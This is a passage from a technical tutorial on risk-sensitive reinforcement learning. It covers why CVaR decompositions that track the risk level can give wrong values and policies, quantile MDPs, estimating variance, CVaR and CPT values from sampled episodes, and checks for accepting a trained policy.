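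The agent starts at a random clause and picks one of its options. It receives +1 if the option requires its variable to be true and −1 if it requires it to be false. It then moves to a state for that variable and chooses a second reward of +1 or −1. Some episodes skip these steps and return 0, so zero variance again requires the two rewards to cancel. A Markov policy has to make the same choice at a variable's state whichever clause it came from, and this choice acts as the variable's truth value. Finding a Markov policy with zero variance therefore means solving the puzzle, and no pseudopolynomial algorithm exists for the Markov version unless P = NP. A reward-tracking policy can reach zero variance by choosing −1 after +1 and +1 after −1.

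For CPT, Brihaye and colleagues prove upper bounds on the running time. If the policy is fixed, the model becomes a Markov chain, and an algorithm can compute the probability of each outcome and then the CPT value in polynomial time. Finding the best policy to a given precision takes at most exponential time, and at most polynomial time in the size of the model if the number of outcomes, the largest outcome value and the precision are all fixed.

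The proof assumes that the weighting curves have a bounded slope, but Tversky and Kahneman's curves do not. Near zero, $w^+(p)$ behaves like $p^{0.61}$, whose slope is infinite at $p = 0$. Using smaller cubes repairs the proof, and the running time remains exponential in the number of outcomes. This upper bound does not show that the problem is hard, since a faster algorithm might exist. Brihaye and colleagues think an approach like theirs is unlikely to be polynomial in the number of outcomes, but they do not prove that CPT optimisation is NP-hard.

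## Recording the risk level instead: right for percentiles, wrong for tail averages

A method that records past reward needs a new grid for each problem, because the range of possible total rewards varies. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so many researchers added the current risk level to the state instead. This works for percentiles, but for CVaR it can produce both a wrong value and a wrong policy.

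### Dividing the worst episodes among the next states

The worst 10% of all episodes rarely consist of the worst 10% from each possible next state. A bad state may contribute most of its episodes and a good one none. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler expressed this as a formula. If the next state is $s$ with probability $p_s$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\alpha_s}\ \sum_s p_s\,\frac{\alpha_s}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_s}(G \mid s), \qquad 0 \le \alpha_s \le 1,\quad \sum_s p_s\,\alpha_s = \alpha .$$

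Here $\alpha_s$ is the fraction of the episodes through $s$ that are among the worst overall, and $p_s\alpha_s/\alpha$ is the share of the tail that passes through $s$. Taking the minimum selects the split that collects the worst episodes. The risk level changes from state to state, but its average stays at $\alpha$.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned this formula into a method for finding policies. For rewards, their Bellman equation becomes

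$$V_k(s,\alpha) = \max_a\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\alpha_{s'}} \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\frac{\alpha_{s'}}{\alpha}\,V_{k-1}(s',\alpha_{s'})\Big].$$

The algorithm stores $V$ at a few risk levels and interpolates $\alpha V$ linearly between them, which makes each minimisation a small linear program. It converges at the same rate as ordinary value iteration. Chow and colleagues claimed that with a fine enough grid, a single run would find the best policy for every starting state and every risk level.

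They tested it on a simulated robot that had to cross a terrain of 3,312 cells with 80 obstacles, using only 21 risk levels. After training, they shifted the obstacles at random to simulate map errors. The policy for a risk level of 11% failed in 5 of 400 runs, while the risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120. The cautious policy's successful routes had a slightly higher average cost, 18.9 against 18.1. The method can produce useful cautious behaviour, but comparing it with a risk-neutral policy cannot show whether another policy has a better CVaR.

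Much later work relied on the same equation. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) lists a faster version by Stanko and Macek, a safety analysis by Chapman and colleagues, papers by Ding and Feinberg on computing optimal policies, an extension by Rigter and colleagues to agents that are uncertain about their model, and a motion planner for automated cars by Jin and colleagues.

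### A two-state counterexample

Hau and colleagues refuted the optimality claim with a single-decision problem. The agent starts in state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability. In $s_2$ it receives a reward of 10. In $s_1$ it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The risk level is 50%.

If the agent takes the sure 0, the worst half of its episodes return 0, so its CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so its CVaR is (0.2·(−50) + 0.3·10)/0.5 = −14. Randomising between the two cannot do better than always taking the sure 0, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

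The risk-level method gives 4. Each row of the table below shows one way to divide the tail between the states, and each entry is the sum that the decomposition formula minimises.

| Level in $s_1$ | Level in $s_2$ | Sure 0 | Gamble | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 60% | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 60% | 40% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| **Lowest over all splits** | | **0** | **−14** | **4** |

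The correct calculation finds the lowest value in each action's column and then picks the better action, which gives 0. The method instead picks the better action in each row and then finds the lowest result, which gives 4. In symbols, it replaces the left-hand side below with the right-hand side:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\alpha_s} \sum_s p_s\frac{\alpha_s}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{CVaR}^{\pi}_{\alpha_s}(G\mid s)\ \le\ \min_{\alpha_s} \sum_s p_s\frac{\alpha_s}{\alpha}\,\max_a \mathrm{CVaR}^{a}_{\alpha_s}(G\mid s).$$

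The inequality always holds, but the two sides can differ. On the right, the action can depend on the split, as if the agent could take the sure 0 when 40% of the episodes in $s_1$ count as bad and the gamble when all of them do. A real agent has to choose an action first, and that choice determines which episodes are the worst. The proof by Chow and colleagues makes the exchange in its induction step, which moves the choice of later actions outside the choice of split.

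The iteration converges to 4, which is the wrong value. A finer grid does not help, because 4 is the exact solution of the method's equation.

Evaluating a fixed policy remains correct as long as its actions do not depend on the recorded risk level, because there is then only one column and no maximum to exchange. Hau and colleagues give a new proof of this and suggest that it is why earlier researchers missed the error. The refutation also does not affect another result of Chow and colleagues, which connects CVaR to errors in the model. A policy's CVaR equals its worst expected return when an adversary may alter the transition probabilities, provided that no episode becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely (20 times at a risk level of 5%).

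### When the policy is wrong too

In the two-state problem, the actions tie at the split the method selects, so the method might still choose the sure 0 by luck. Hau and colleagues therefore give another example, in which the chosen policy is clearly worse than the best one. Half of all episodes return 200, and in the other half the agent reaches a state with three options.

| Option | Payoffs | CVaR at 25% | CVaR at 50% | CVaR at 75% |
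|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 67 |
| Small gamble | −100 or 400, equally likely | −100 | **50** | 100 |
| Large gamble | −600 with probability 0.25, otherwise 600 | −200 | 0 | **133** |

The CVaR figures cover all episodes, including those that return 200. At a risk level of 50%, the small gamble is best, with a CVaR of 50. But within the state itself, the small gamble never has the highest CVaR at any level, so the method picks one of the other two options and reports a CVaR of 100, when the true value is 0. Hau and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily large and can occur at any risk level strictly between 0 and 1.

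Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain when the reported value of such a policy is wrong. They call the difference between the reported value and the true CVaR the evaluation gap, and they prove that it is never negative. It is zero exactly when one can assign a risk level to every point of every episode so that these conditions all hold:

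- **The tail is right.** The level starts at $\alpha$ and ends at 1 for episodes entirely in the worst fraction, at 0 for those outside it, and in between for those that count partly.
- **The average is right.** At each step, the average of the possible next levels equals the present level.
- **The actions match.** The policy's action at each assigned level is the one the agent actually takes.

In the three-option example, the method's policy takes the sure 0 at levels up to 50% and the large gamble above that. Starting from 50%, the recorded level stays at 50% in both halves, so the agent takes the sure 0. The worst half of the episodes is then the half in which it had to choose, so the level there should be 100%. But at 100% the policy takes the large gamble, which contradicts the choice that made 100% the right level. The recursion never evaluates the tail that the agent actually faces.

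For some policies that use the risk level, there is no gap between the method's value and the true CVaR. For example, a policy that takes the small gamble at levels of 50% or more and the sure 0 at lower levels receives the correct value of 50. The method does not select it because another policy has an inflated value of 100. Godbout and Durand leave open whether the best policy for a given starting level can always take a form without a gap, and whether a gap can be detected without computing the true CVaR.

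They also prove that in some problems, no single policy based on the state and the risk level is optimal for every starting level. In the same example, the best action is the sure 0 for a starting level of 25%, the small gamble for 50% and the large gamble for 75%. In each case, half of the episodes that reach the decision belong to the tail, so the agent arrives in the same state with the same recorded level, 50%, even though the best action differs. Better training could not fix this, because the policy has no information that distinguishes the three cases.

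Godbout and Durand conclude that designers should train a policy for one target risk level instead of one policy for all levels. This is sound advice for methods that record the risk level, but recording the remaining threshold, as in the previous section, avoids the problem. Here the thresholds for the three starting levels are 0, 200 and 600. The sure 0 has the smallest average shortfall at 0, the small gamble at 200 and the large gamble at 600, so the threshold distinguishes three cases that can't be told apart by the risk level.

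Methods that compute an optimal policy for CVaR should record past reward or the remaining threshold. Someone who already has a policy from a risk-level method should treat the reported value as an upper limit and measure the CVaR of the policy's actual returns.

### Entropic value-at-risk

A similar method for the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) fails even when the policy is fixed. EVaR is a more cautious relative of CVaR, built from exponential utility:

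$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(G) = \sup_{\beta>0}\Big\{U_\beta(G) + \frac{\log\alpha}{\beta}\Big\}.$$

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) equals the worst expected return over all probability distributions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one is at most $-\log\alpha$. In 2022, Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai proposed decomposing it using the same rule for changing risk levels that is used for CVaR. Hau and colleagues' counterexample involves no decisions. The return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the risk level is 75%. The proposed formula gives 0.33, which is the CVaR, while the true EVaR is about 0.14.

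The error arises because the CVaR rule limits how much more likely each state can become, and EVaR has no such limit. Hau and colleagues derive a correct formula for fixed policies, but using it to choose actions still requires the invalid exchange. The definition above is safer to use because the searches over $\beta$ and over policies are both maximisations, so a designer can solve the exponential-utility problem for many values of $\beta$ and keep the best result.

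### Why percentiles escape the problem

For a percentile, the risk level is a budget of permitted failures. To reach a target in all but a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, the agent can allow more failures in some states and fewer in others, as long as the average stays within the budget:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{\alpha_s}\ \min_s\ \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha_s}(G\mid s), \qquad \sum_s p_s\,\alpha_s \le \alpha .$$

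The split now comes from a maximisation, as does the best policy, and the order of two maximisations doesn't affect the result. The remaining minimum over states causes no trouble, because the policy can choose a separate action in each state.

In the two-state problem with a risk level of 20%, the best split permits failure in 40% of the episodes from $s_1$ and in none from $s_2$. Apart from those failures, the gamble guarantees 100 in $s_1$, and $s_2$ guarantees 10, so the percentile is 10. The gamble achieves this, since it returns less than 10 in exactly 20% of all episodes.

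*Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) introduced the percentile method and applied it to deciding when a patient should start HIV treatment. Hau and colleagues found a technical error in the method. Li and colleagues defined their objective as the lowest valid value of the percentile, but their equations compute the highest, which is the VaR. The two differ only when the percentile is not unique. If a fair coin pays 0 or 1, for example, any number from 0 to 1 is a valid 50th percentile, so the equations give 1 instead of 0. To obtain the lowest value, the average permitted failure rate must stay strictly below $\alpha$, and the minimum must skip any state where failure is always permitted.

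### Learning percentiles from samples

Finding the best split requires the transition probabilities. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, remove this requirement by drawing the next risk level at random:

$$q_k(s,\alpha,a) = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big(R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{k-1}(s',u,a')\Big),$$

where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the next state $s'$. This looks like a nested objective, but it gives the percentile of the total return, because the level varies over its whole range instead of staying at $\alpha$.

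In state $s_1$ of the two-state problem, the best achievable percentile is 0 for $u$ below 40% and 100 for $u$ above 40%. In $s_2$, it is 10 for every $u$. Drawing both the state and $u$ at random gives 0 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The 20% percentile of this distribution is 10, as before.

No single policy produces that distribution, since the 0 comes from the sure option and the 100 from the gamble. A percentile is only one point of the distribution, and for each point there is a policy that achieves it. CVaR averages over many points, which can come from different policies. The worst half of the combined distribution averages 6, although no policy has a CVaR above 0.

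After each reward, the agent subtracts it from its current value, divides by $\gamma$, and looks up the lowest risk level at which the result is still achievable from the new state. Recording the risk level is therefore another way to track the remaining target.

A computer can store only finitely many risk levels, so the rest must be rounded. Rounding down gives a lower bound on the best percentile, and rounding up gives an upper bound. Hau and colleagues prove that the policy computed from the lower bound achieves at least that bound.

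To learn from samples, the basic update raises an estimate by a step proportional to $\alpha$ when the sampled target is higher and lowers it by a step proportional to $1-\alpha$ when the target is lower. These changes balance when a fraction $\alpha$ of the targets lies below the estimate. With discrete rewards, they may balance anywhere in an interval, so the algorithm smooths the rule slightly to get a unique answer. The estimates then converge with probability 1 if the agent keeps updating every combination of time step, state, level and action with suitably shrinking step sizes. This guarantee covers finite horizons and values stored in tables, but gives no rate of convergence. The estimates converge to the solution of the smoothed, rounded equation, which may differ slightly from the exact percentile.

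Hau and colleagues compared the policies from their equation with five alternatives on seven small problems, using 4,096 risk levels and 10,000 test episodes per policy. At the 25th percentile, their method scored highest on five problems and tied for the highest score on two. In one inventory problem it reached 968.3, between its computed bounds of 967.6 and 970.1, while the best alternative reached 957.5. Some of the alternatives were designed for the mean, CVaR or EVaR rather than a percentile, so the comparison with two other percentile-based methods is more informative. The new method beat both on the same five problems.

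These policies came from dynamic programming with a known model. In a separate test with 256 levels, the Q-learning values approached those from dynamic programming as the number of samples grew, and the resulting policies performed similarly.

### How to check a published algorithm

The equations usually show whether an algorithm makes the illegal exchange:

1. **Find the added variable.** If it is the reward so far or a remaining threshold, the algorithm avoids this error. If it is a risk level that changes from step to step, continue. (A CVaR equation that applies the same fixed level at every step optimises a nested objective, which is a different problem.)
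2. **Find the objective.** For a percentile, the equation should maximise over the split of the risk level. For CVaR or EVaR, continue.
3. **Find the choice of action.** A maximum over later actions inside a minimum over splits or probability weights is the flawed step. In papers that minimise costs, it appears as a minimum inside a maximum. If the policy is fixed and ignores the risk level, the CVaR formula is correct, but the EVaR formula with the same levels is not.

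If the equations are unclear, a reader can test the code on the two-state problem without discounting. A risk level of 50% works well because it is the same whether a paper measures from the worst outcomes or uses a confidence level. A correct CVaR method returns 0, and a flawed one returns 4 (or −4 if it uses costs). The three-option problem, run next at the same level, tests the action as well as the value. A correct method chooses the small gamble and returns 50.

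## Measuring a policy's risk from sampled episodes

An evaluator who doesn't know the transition probabilities can still estimate a fixed policy's risk from the returns of many episodes. This works whichever algorithm trained the policy, and it will show when the value computed by a risk-level method is too high. The estimates are easy to compute, but those that depend on rare outcomes need far more episodes than an estimate of the mean.

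### Four estimates from ten returns

Suppose ten episodes gave these returns, sorted from worst to best: −10, −2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 18. Their mean is 4.

The squared distances from the mean add up to 468, and dividing by 9 gives a sample variance of 52. Dividing by 10 would give 46.8, but that method underestimates the variance on average because the mean comes from the same data. The two extreme returns, −10 and 18, account for 84% of the 468.

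The percentile at risk level $\alpha$ can be estimated as the lowest return left after removing the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the returns. At 20%, this is the third-lowest return, 1. Any number from −2 to 1 is a valid 20th percentile of this list, and software packages use different conventions. NumPy, for example, interpolates by default and gives 0.4.

The 20% CVaR is −6, the average of the worst two returns. At 25%, the tail contains two and a half returns, so the estimate is (−10 − 2 + ½·1)/2.5 = −4.6.

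Prashanth and Fu also give estimates that process one return at a time, which avoids storing and sorting them. The running percentile $\xi$ moves in unequal steps, as in the Q-learning method for percentiles: at a risk level of 20%, a return below $\xi$ lowers it four times as far as a higher one raises it. The running CVaR is the plain average of $\xi - \max(\xi - G, 0)/\alpha$ over the returns $G$. (In their printed update, the previous CVaR estimate stands where the new return should be.)

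The CPT value needs the whole sorted list, because the weight of a return depends on its rank. With $n$ returns, the $i$-th smallest has the weight

$$w^+\!\Big(\tfrac{n-i+1}{n}\Big) - w^+\!\Big(\tfrac{n-i}{n}\Big) \ \text{ if it is a gain}, \qquad w^-\!\Big(\tfrac{i}{n}\Big) - w^-\!\Big(\tfrac{i-1}{n}\Big) \ \text{ if it is a loss}.$$

With a reference point of 0 and Tversky and Kahneman's curves, the calculation is as follows.

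| Return | Value $v(x)$ | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −17.07 | 0.170 | −2.90 |
| −2 | −4.14 | 0.087 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.074 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.060 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 3.39 | 0.053 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 4.12 | 0.051 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 4.84 | 0.052 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 5.54 | 0.058 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 6.23 | 0.074 | 0.46 |
| 18 | 12.72 | 0.186 | 2.37 |
| **Total** | | | **0.76** |

A sure payment of about 0.73 has the same CPT value as the sampled returns, although their mean is 4. The best episode accounts for more than half of the value from gains.

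This makes small programming differences matter. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) introduced the estimator, but its printed algorithm shifts the weights for gains by one rank, so the largest gain has no weight. On this list, it gives −0.83 instead of 0.76. The two versions agree in the limit of many episodes if the utilities are bounded, but the later formula, used in the table, is safer with a few dozen episodes.

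The CVaR estimate has a different problem. It is too optimistic on average, because it maximises over the threshold $\nu$ using the sampled returns, and the maximum partly fits chance variation in them. The earlier policy, which returns 110 in 95% of episodes and −90 in the rest, has a true 5% CVaR of −90. With twenty episodes, the estimate is the lowest return. It is 110 whenever no loss occurs, which happens 36% of the time, so the estimate averages about −18.

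### Learning the variance one transition at a time

Temporal-difference learning can estimate the variance without waiting for complete returns, which helps when episodes are long or never end. It uses the earlier recursion for the expected squared return $M(s)$. The agent stores $V(s)$ and $M(s)$ for each state. After each transition it updates $V(s)$ as usual and moves $M(s)$ a small step towards $r^2 + 2\gamma r V(s') + \gamma^2 M(s')$. The variance estimate is $M(s) - V(s)^2$.

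In the workshop with two days left, a machine that runs fast earns 4. If it survives, tomorrow's value is 4 and tomorrow's squared return is 16, so the target for $M$ is 16 + 32 + 16 = 64. If it wears out, the target is 16. The two targets average 40, and subtracting the square of the mean return, 6² = 36, leaves a variance of 4.

The equation for $M$ contains $V$, which is itself still being learned, so it is not obvious that the pair converges. Suppose the errors in $V$ and $M$ are at most $e_V$ and $e_M$, and no reward exceeds $R$ in absolute value. One exact sweep of both equations leaves errors of at most

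$$\gamma\, e_V \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma^2 e_M + 2\gamma R\, e_V .$$

The error in $M$ can grow at first. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $R = 1$, an error of 1 in $V$ and none in $M$, one sweep can raise the error in $M$ from 0 to 1.8. But a weighted sum of the two errors always shrinks if the error in $V$ has enough weight. With a weight of 36 on $e_V$ and 1 on the error in $M$, the sum in this example falls from 36 to at most 34.2, and every sweep multiplies it by at most 0.95. The joint update is therefore a contraction, so the two equations have a unique solution and the standard convergence theory applies.

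Tamar and colleagues prove the same property for episodic problems in which $V$ and $M$ are linear functions of a few features of the state. If each sweep shrinks the weighted error by a factor $\beta$, the final error is at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times the error of the best fit possible with those features. The bound does not guarantee that $M - V^2$ is positive, so they add a version of the method that constrains it to be.

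The subtraction also magnifies small errors. If the mean return is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 10, then $M$ is 1,000,100, and an error of 0.01% in $M$ is as large as the variance. When every episode has the same length, subtracting a constant from every reward to bring the mean return near zero reduces the problem without changing the variance.

How much data does this take? Peng (2026), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data*, gives bounds for learning from one continuous run with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\mu$ be the long-run fraction of time spent in the rarest state. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a start-up cost, the number of transitions sufficient for an error of $\varepsilon$ in every state is of the order

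$$\frac{1}{\mu\,\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\ \text{ for the mean}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu\,\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5}\ \text{ for the variance}.$$

The variance bound is larger by a factor of 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Part of this gap comes from the units, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ the return lies between 0 and 100 but its variance can reach 2,500, so the same $\varepsilon$ is stricter for the variance. Peng proves that no method can do much better than the first bound in general. The start-up time is the longest expected time to reach one state from another when the process runs backwards. If the data come from a different policy, both counts also grow in proportion to the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities.

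In *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, Pan and Schölkopf (2026) prove for values stored in tables that, with enough data, temporal-difference estimates of the mean return vary no more from one dataset to another than averages of complete returns do. One reason is that temporal-difference learning pools episodes that pass through the same later state, even if they started differently.

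### Estimating the variance directly

A second method avoids the subtraction. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, treat the squared temporal-difference error as a reward. For the ordinary return, with $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, the variance satisfies

$$\sigma^2(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta^2 + \gamma^2 \sigma^2(s') \,\big|\, s\,\big],$$

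which is Sobel's recursion in a form suited to sampling. In the workshop example, $\delta$ is 2 or −2 and no variance remains afterwards, so the answer is again 4. With a table that starts at zero and step sizes of at most 1, the estimate can never become negative.

For one fixed policy whose $V$ is known, temporal-difference learning can solve the equation above like any other Bellman equation. Prashanth and Fu reject direct estimation because Sobel's equation is not monotone, but the lack of monotonicity is a problem only for comparing policies.

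The direct method is the better default for a single policy. Sherstan and colleagues compared it with the second-moment method on a chain of four states with random rewards, averaging 30 runs. When $V$ and the variance estimates learned at the same speed, the methods behaved alike. When $V$ learned ten times faster, the second-moment estimate first dropped well below zero, because $M$ lagged behind $V^2$, while the direct estimate rose smoothly to the correct value. Even with $V$ fixed at its true value, the second-moment estimates were noisier. Errors in $V$ still affect the direct method, but its recursion is off by at most $3\varepsilon$ if the squared error and a related covariance term are both at most $\varepsilon$.

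### Uncertainty about a value is not variance of the return

*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two statistical techniques for putting confidence intervals around learned values, instead of learning a variance function. Online bootstrapping keeps ten extra tables of $Q$-values, updates each on a random half of the transitions, and measures how much the tables differ. Random scaling measures how far the main table's values have fluctuated around their running average. The agent subtracts a multiple of the result from each action's value.

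Neither the disagreement between bootstrap tables nor random scaling measures the variance of the return. If a return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, its variance is 25 however many episodes the agent sees, but the variance of its estimated mean is 0.25 after 100 episodes and 0.025 after 1,000. The disagreement between bootstrap tables similarly vanishes as learning converges with shrinking step sizes. Random scaling corrects for the amount of data, but it still measures noise in the learning updates.

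Panda and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge as long as the penalty stays bounded, and present this as an advantage over methods that need an accurate variance estimate. This condition makes convergence easier to prove, but a constant penalty for every action would also satisfy it without changing the agent's choices. They acknowledge that the resulting policies may differ from those for the true variance. The evidence that the method reduces risk therefore has to come from the returns of the trained policies. In their manufacturing simulation, random scaling reduced the standard deviation of the return by 63% and the bootstrap version reduced it by 44%, each at its best setting. At a smaller setting, the bootstrap version increased it from 4.48 to 5.55.

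### Learning the whole return distribution

A distributional critic estimates many features of the return at once. In the quantile-regression version, which Will Dabney and colleagues brought to deep reinforcement learning, a network outputs $N$ numbers for each state and action, and the $i$-th estimates the return's percentile at level $(2i-1)/2N$. After a transition, the agent uses the next state's numbers $q_j(s')$ to form the targets $r + \gamma q_j(s')$. It then moves each number for the current state and action up or down with unequal steps, as in the running percentile above.

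An evaluator can then treat the $N$ numbers as a sorted list of returns. The accuracy of the results depends on the Wasserstein distance $w$, the average gap between the estimated and true percentiles over all levels.

| Quantity | How to read it off | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average all $N$ numbers | $w$ |
| Variance | Average their squared distances from the mean | $2w$ times the range of returns |
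| CVaR | Average the lowest fraction $\alpha$ | $w/\alpha$ |
| Percentile | Take the number at level $\alpha$ | No limit in terms of $w$ alone |
| CPT value | Apply the rank weights | Shrinks more slowly than $w$ |

*A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, gives the CVaR bound. Under this bound, an average gap of 1 can produce an error of up to 20 in the 5% CVaR and up to 100 in the 1% CVaR. The error is that large only if the whole gap lies in the tail, but the critic has the least data there.

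A small error in the estimated return distribution can cause a large error in a percentile. If a policy returns 0 with probability 5.1% and 100 otherwise, its 5% percentile is 0. If the critic estimates the probability of a 0 return at 4.9%, its estimate of the percentile is 100, although $w$ is only 0.2.

If a critic has 32 quantile outputs, the lowest is at the 1.6% level, so none lies within the worst 1% of returns. A simple test of a critic is to run new episodes and measure the share whose returns fall below its predicted 10th percentile. If that share is far from 10%, the critic is wrong and its other risk estimates deserve little trust.

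### How many episodes are enough

A sample of 1,000 episodes contains only 10 in the worst 1%. For normally distributed returns, standard large-sample formulas give the following errors.

| Estimate | Standard error with 1,000 episodes, in standard deviations of the return | Episodes needed to match the mean's precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| 5% percentile | 0.067 | 4,500 |
| 5% CVaR | 0.078 | 6,100 |
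| 1% percentile | 0.118 | 14,000 |
| 1% CVaR | 0.145 | 21,000 |

Real returns often have heavier tails, which makes the last rows worse. Suppose a policy loses 1,000 in an average of one episode per 1,000. These losses lower the 1% CVaR by about 100, yet a test of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If no failure occurs in 1,000 episodes, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

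Concentration bounds limit the probability of a large error without assuming a normal distribution. For returns whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, Tan and colleagues give a bound in which the error of the CVaR estimate shrinks like $1/(\alpha\sqrt n)$. This rate is useful for planning, since halving the error takes four times as many episodes, but the constants are too large to be useful. At a 5% risk level and 1,000 episodes, the bound guarantees only that the estimate is within about 230$\sigma$ of the truth, and guaranteeing an error below $\sigma$ takes more than 50 million episodes. Tan and colleagues note that bounds based on percentiles have better constants, but these depend on features of the distribution that the evaluator does not know.

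A more practical bound is available if the evaluator knows the lowest possible return. With 95% confidence, the frequencies observed in 1,000 episodes understate the probability of falling below any given level by at most 3.9 percentage points. The evaluator can therefore calculate a cautious 10% CVaR by assuming that 3.9% of episodes have the lowest possible return and filling the remaining 6.1% with the worst returns observed. At a 1% risk level, this method simply gives the lowest possible return, so the 1,000 episodes add no information about the worst 1%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of that tail, takes about 1.5 million episodes.

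A confidence interval for a percentile is simpler and requires no assumption about the distribution's shape. With 1,000 independent episodes, the 37th and 65th smallest returns enclose the true 5% percentile with about 96% confidence. For the 1% percentile, the 4th and 17th smallest returns give the same confidence. The interval can be wide in reward units if few returns fall near the percentile.

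CPT estimates can converge more slowly because the weighting curve is steep near zero. Prashanth and colleagues describe this steepness with an exponent $\eta$, such that changing a probability by $p$ changes its weight by at most a constant times $p^\eta$. The number of episodes needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^{2/\eta}$. If the curve's slope is bounded, $\eta = 1$ and the number grows at the usual rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$. For Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, $\eta$ is 0.61, so halving the error takes nearly ten times as many episodes, rather than four times as many.

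Suppose all returns are gains and the evaluator wants an error of at most 10% of the largest possible utility, with 95% confidence. The bound in Tan and colleagues' survey requires about 18,000 episodes, compared with about 180 when probabilities are undistorted. These figures are for the worst case. If only a few different returns are possible and none is very rare, the probability-weighting curve has a moderate slope at the probabilities that affect the estimate, and the error eventually shrinks at the usual rate as episodes are added.

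If the evaluator controls a simulator, they can make rare events more frequent and correct for it afterwards. For example, a breakdown with a true probability of 0.1% could be made to occur in 10% of simulated episodes, with each breakdown episode given a weight of 1/100. A run of 1,000 episodes would then contain about 100 breakdowns instead of one. Prashanth and Fu call such techniques essential for CVaR, though in 2018 they knew of none with a convergence proof in reinforcement learning. The evaluator must also know which events cause the bad returns.

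### An acceptance test for a trained policy

The evaluator should write down the objective, risk level and required score before looking at any results. Six checks then cover the main ways a policy can look safer than it is.

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Fresh episodes, run after all tuning is finished | A policy that won the selection by luck |
| Several training seeds | A method that succeeds only in some training runs |
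| A confidence interval on the tail | A claim that rests on a handful of bad episodes |
| A risk-neutral baseline | Caution that ordinary training would also have produced, and the cost in average return |
| The full return distribution | Discarded rewards, and disasters below the chosen percentile |
| A rerun under changed dynamics | A policy that is safe only if the simulator's probabilities are exactly right |

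If a team measures the 5% CVaR of twenty equally good policies and keeps the one that scores best, that policy's score will on average be almost two standard errors too high. Measuring the chosen policy again on fresh episodes removes this bias, but only if the team doesn't choose again after seeing the new results.

A team approving one trained policy should run most of its episodes on that policy, but a team approving a training method needs many training runs with different seeds, because episodes from the same run share one policy's mistakes. Panda and colleagues trained ten policies per setting and ran each for 40 episodes. Treating these as 400 independent episodes would make the confidence interval too narrow. It is better to resample whole training runs, or to score each policy separately and compute the interval from the ten scores. If one run in ten fails badly, the worst 10% of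 the pooled episodes will come mostly from that run, while averaging the ten separate scores may hide the failure.

The baseline also needs several seeds. In the manufacturing study, setting the penalty to zero should make the two versions the same risk-neutral algorithm, yet their baselines had standard deviations of 6.78 and 4.48. This gap is larger than many improvements a paper might report, and its source is unclear. Where the simulator allows it, running the candidate and the baseline on the same random events makes their difference easier to measure.

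The results for random scaling also show why one risk figure is not enough.

| Penalty | Mean return | Standard deviation | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

The policy with a penalty of 1 has a higher mean return and a better tail than the policy with a penalty of 0.01, which Panda and colleagues select for its low spread. They describe a penalty of 1 as excessive. Much of the baseline's spread lay above its mean. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have a 10% CVaR of about 47, below the actual 50.77. Cutting the spread by 63% therefore removed many good episodes and improved the tail by less than 2. A plot of all the returns, with the worst ones listed individually, would show this.

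For the last check, the evaluator changes the least certain probabilities, such as how often a machine wears out or how far an obstacle lies from its mapped position, and repeats the comparison with the baseline. The changes should be large enough to cover plausible errors in the model, and the evaluator should choose them before seeing how the policy performs under them. Running more episodes in the original simulator cannot replace this check, because it only makes the estimate of risk under the original probabilities more precise.

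## Training a policy for mean and variance

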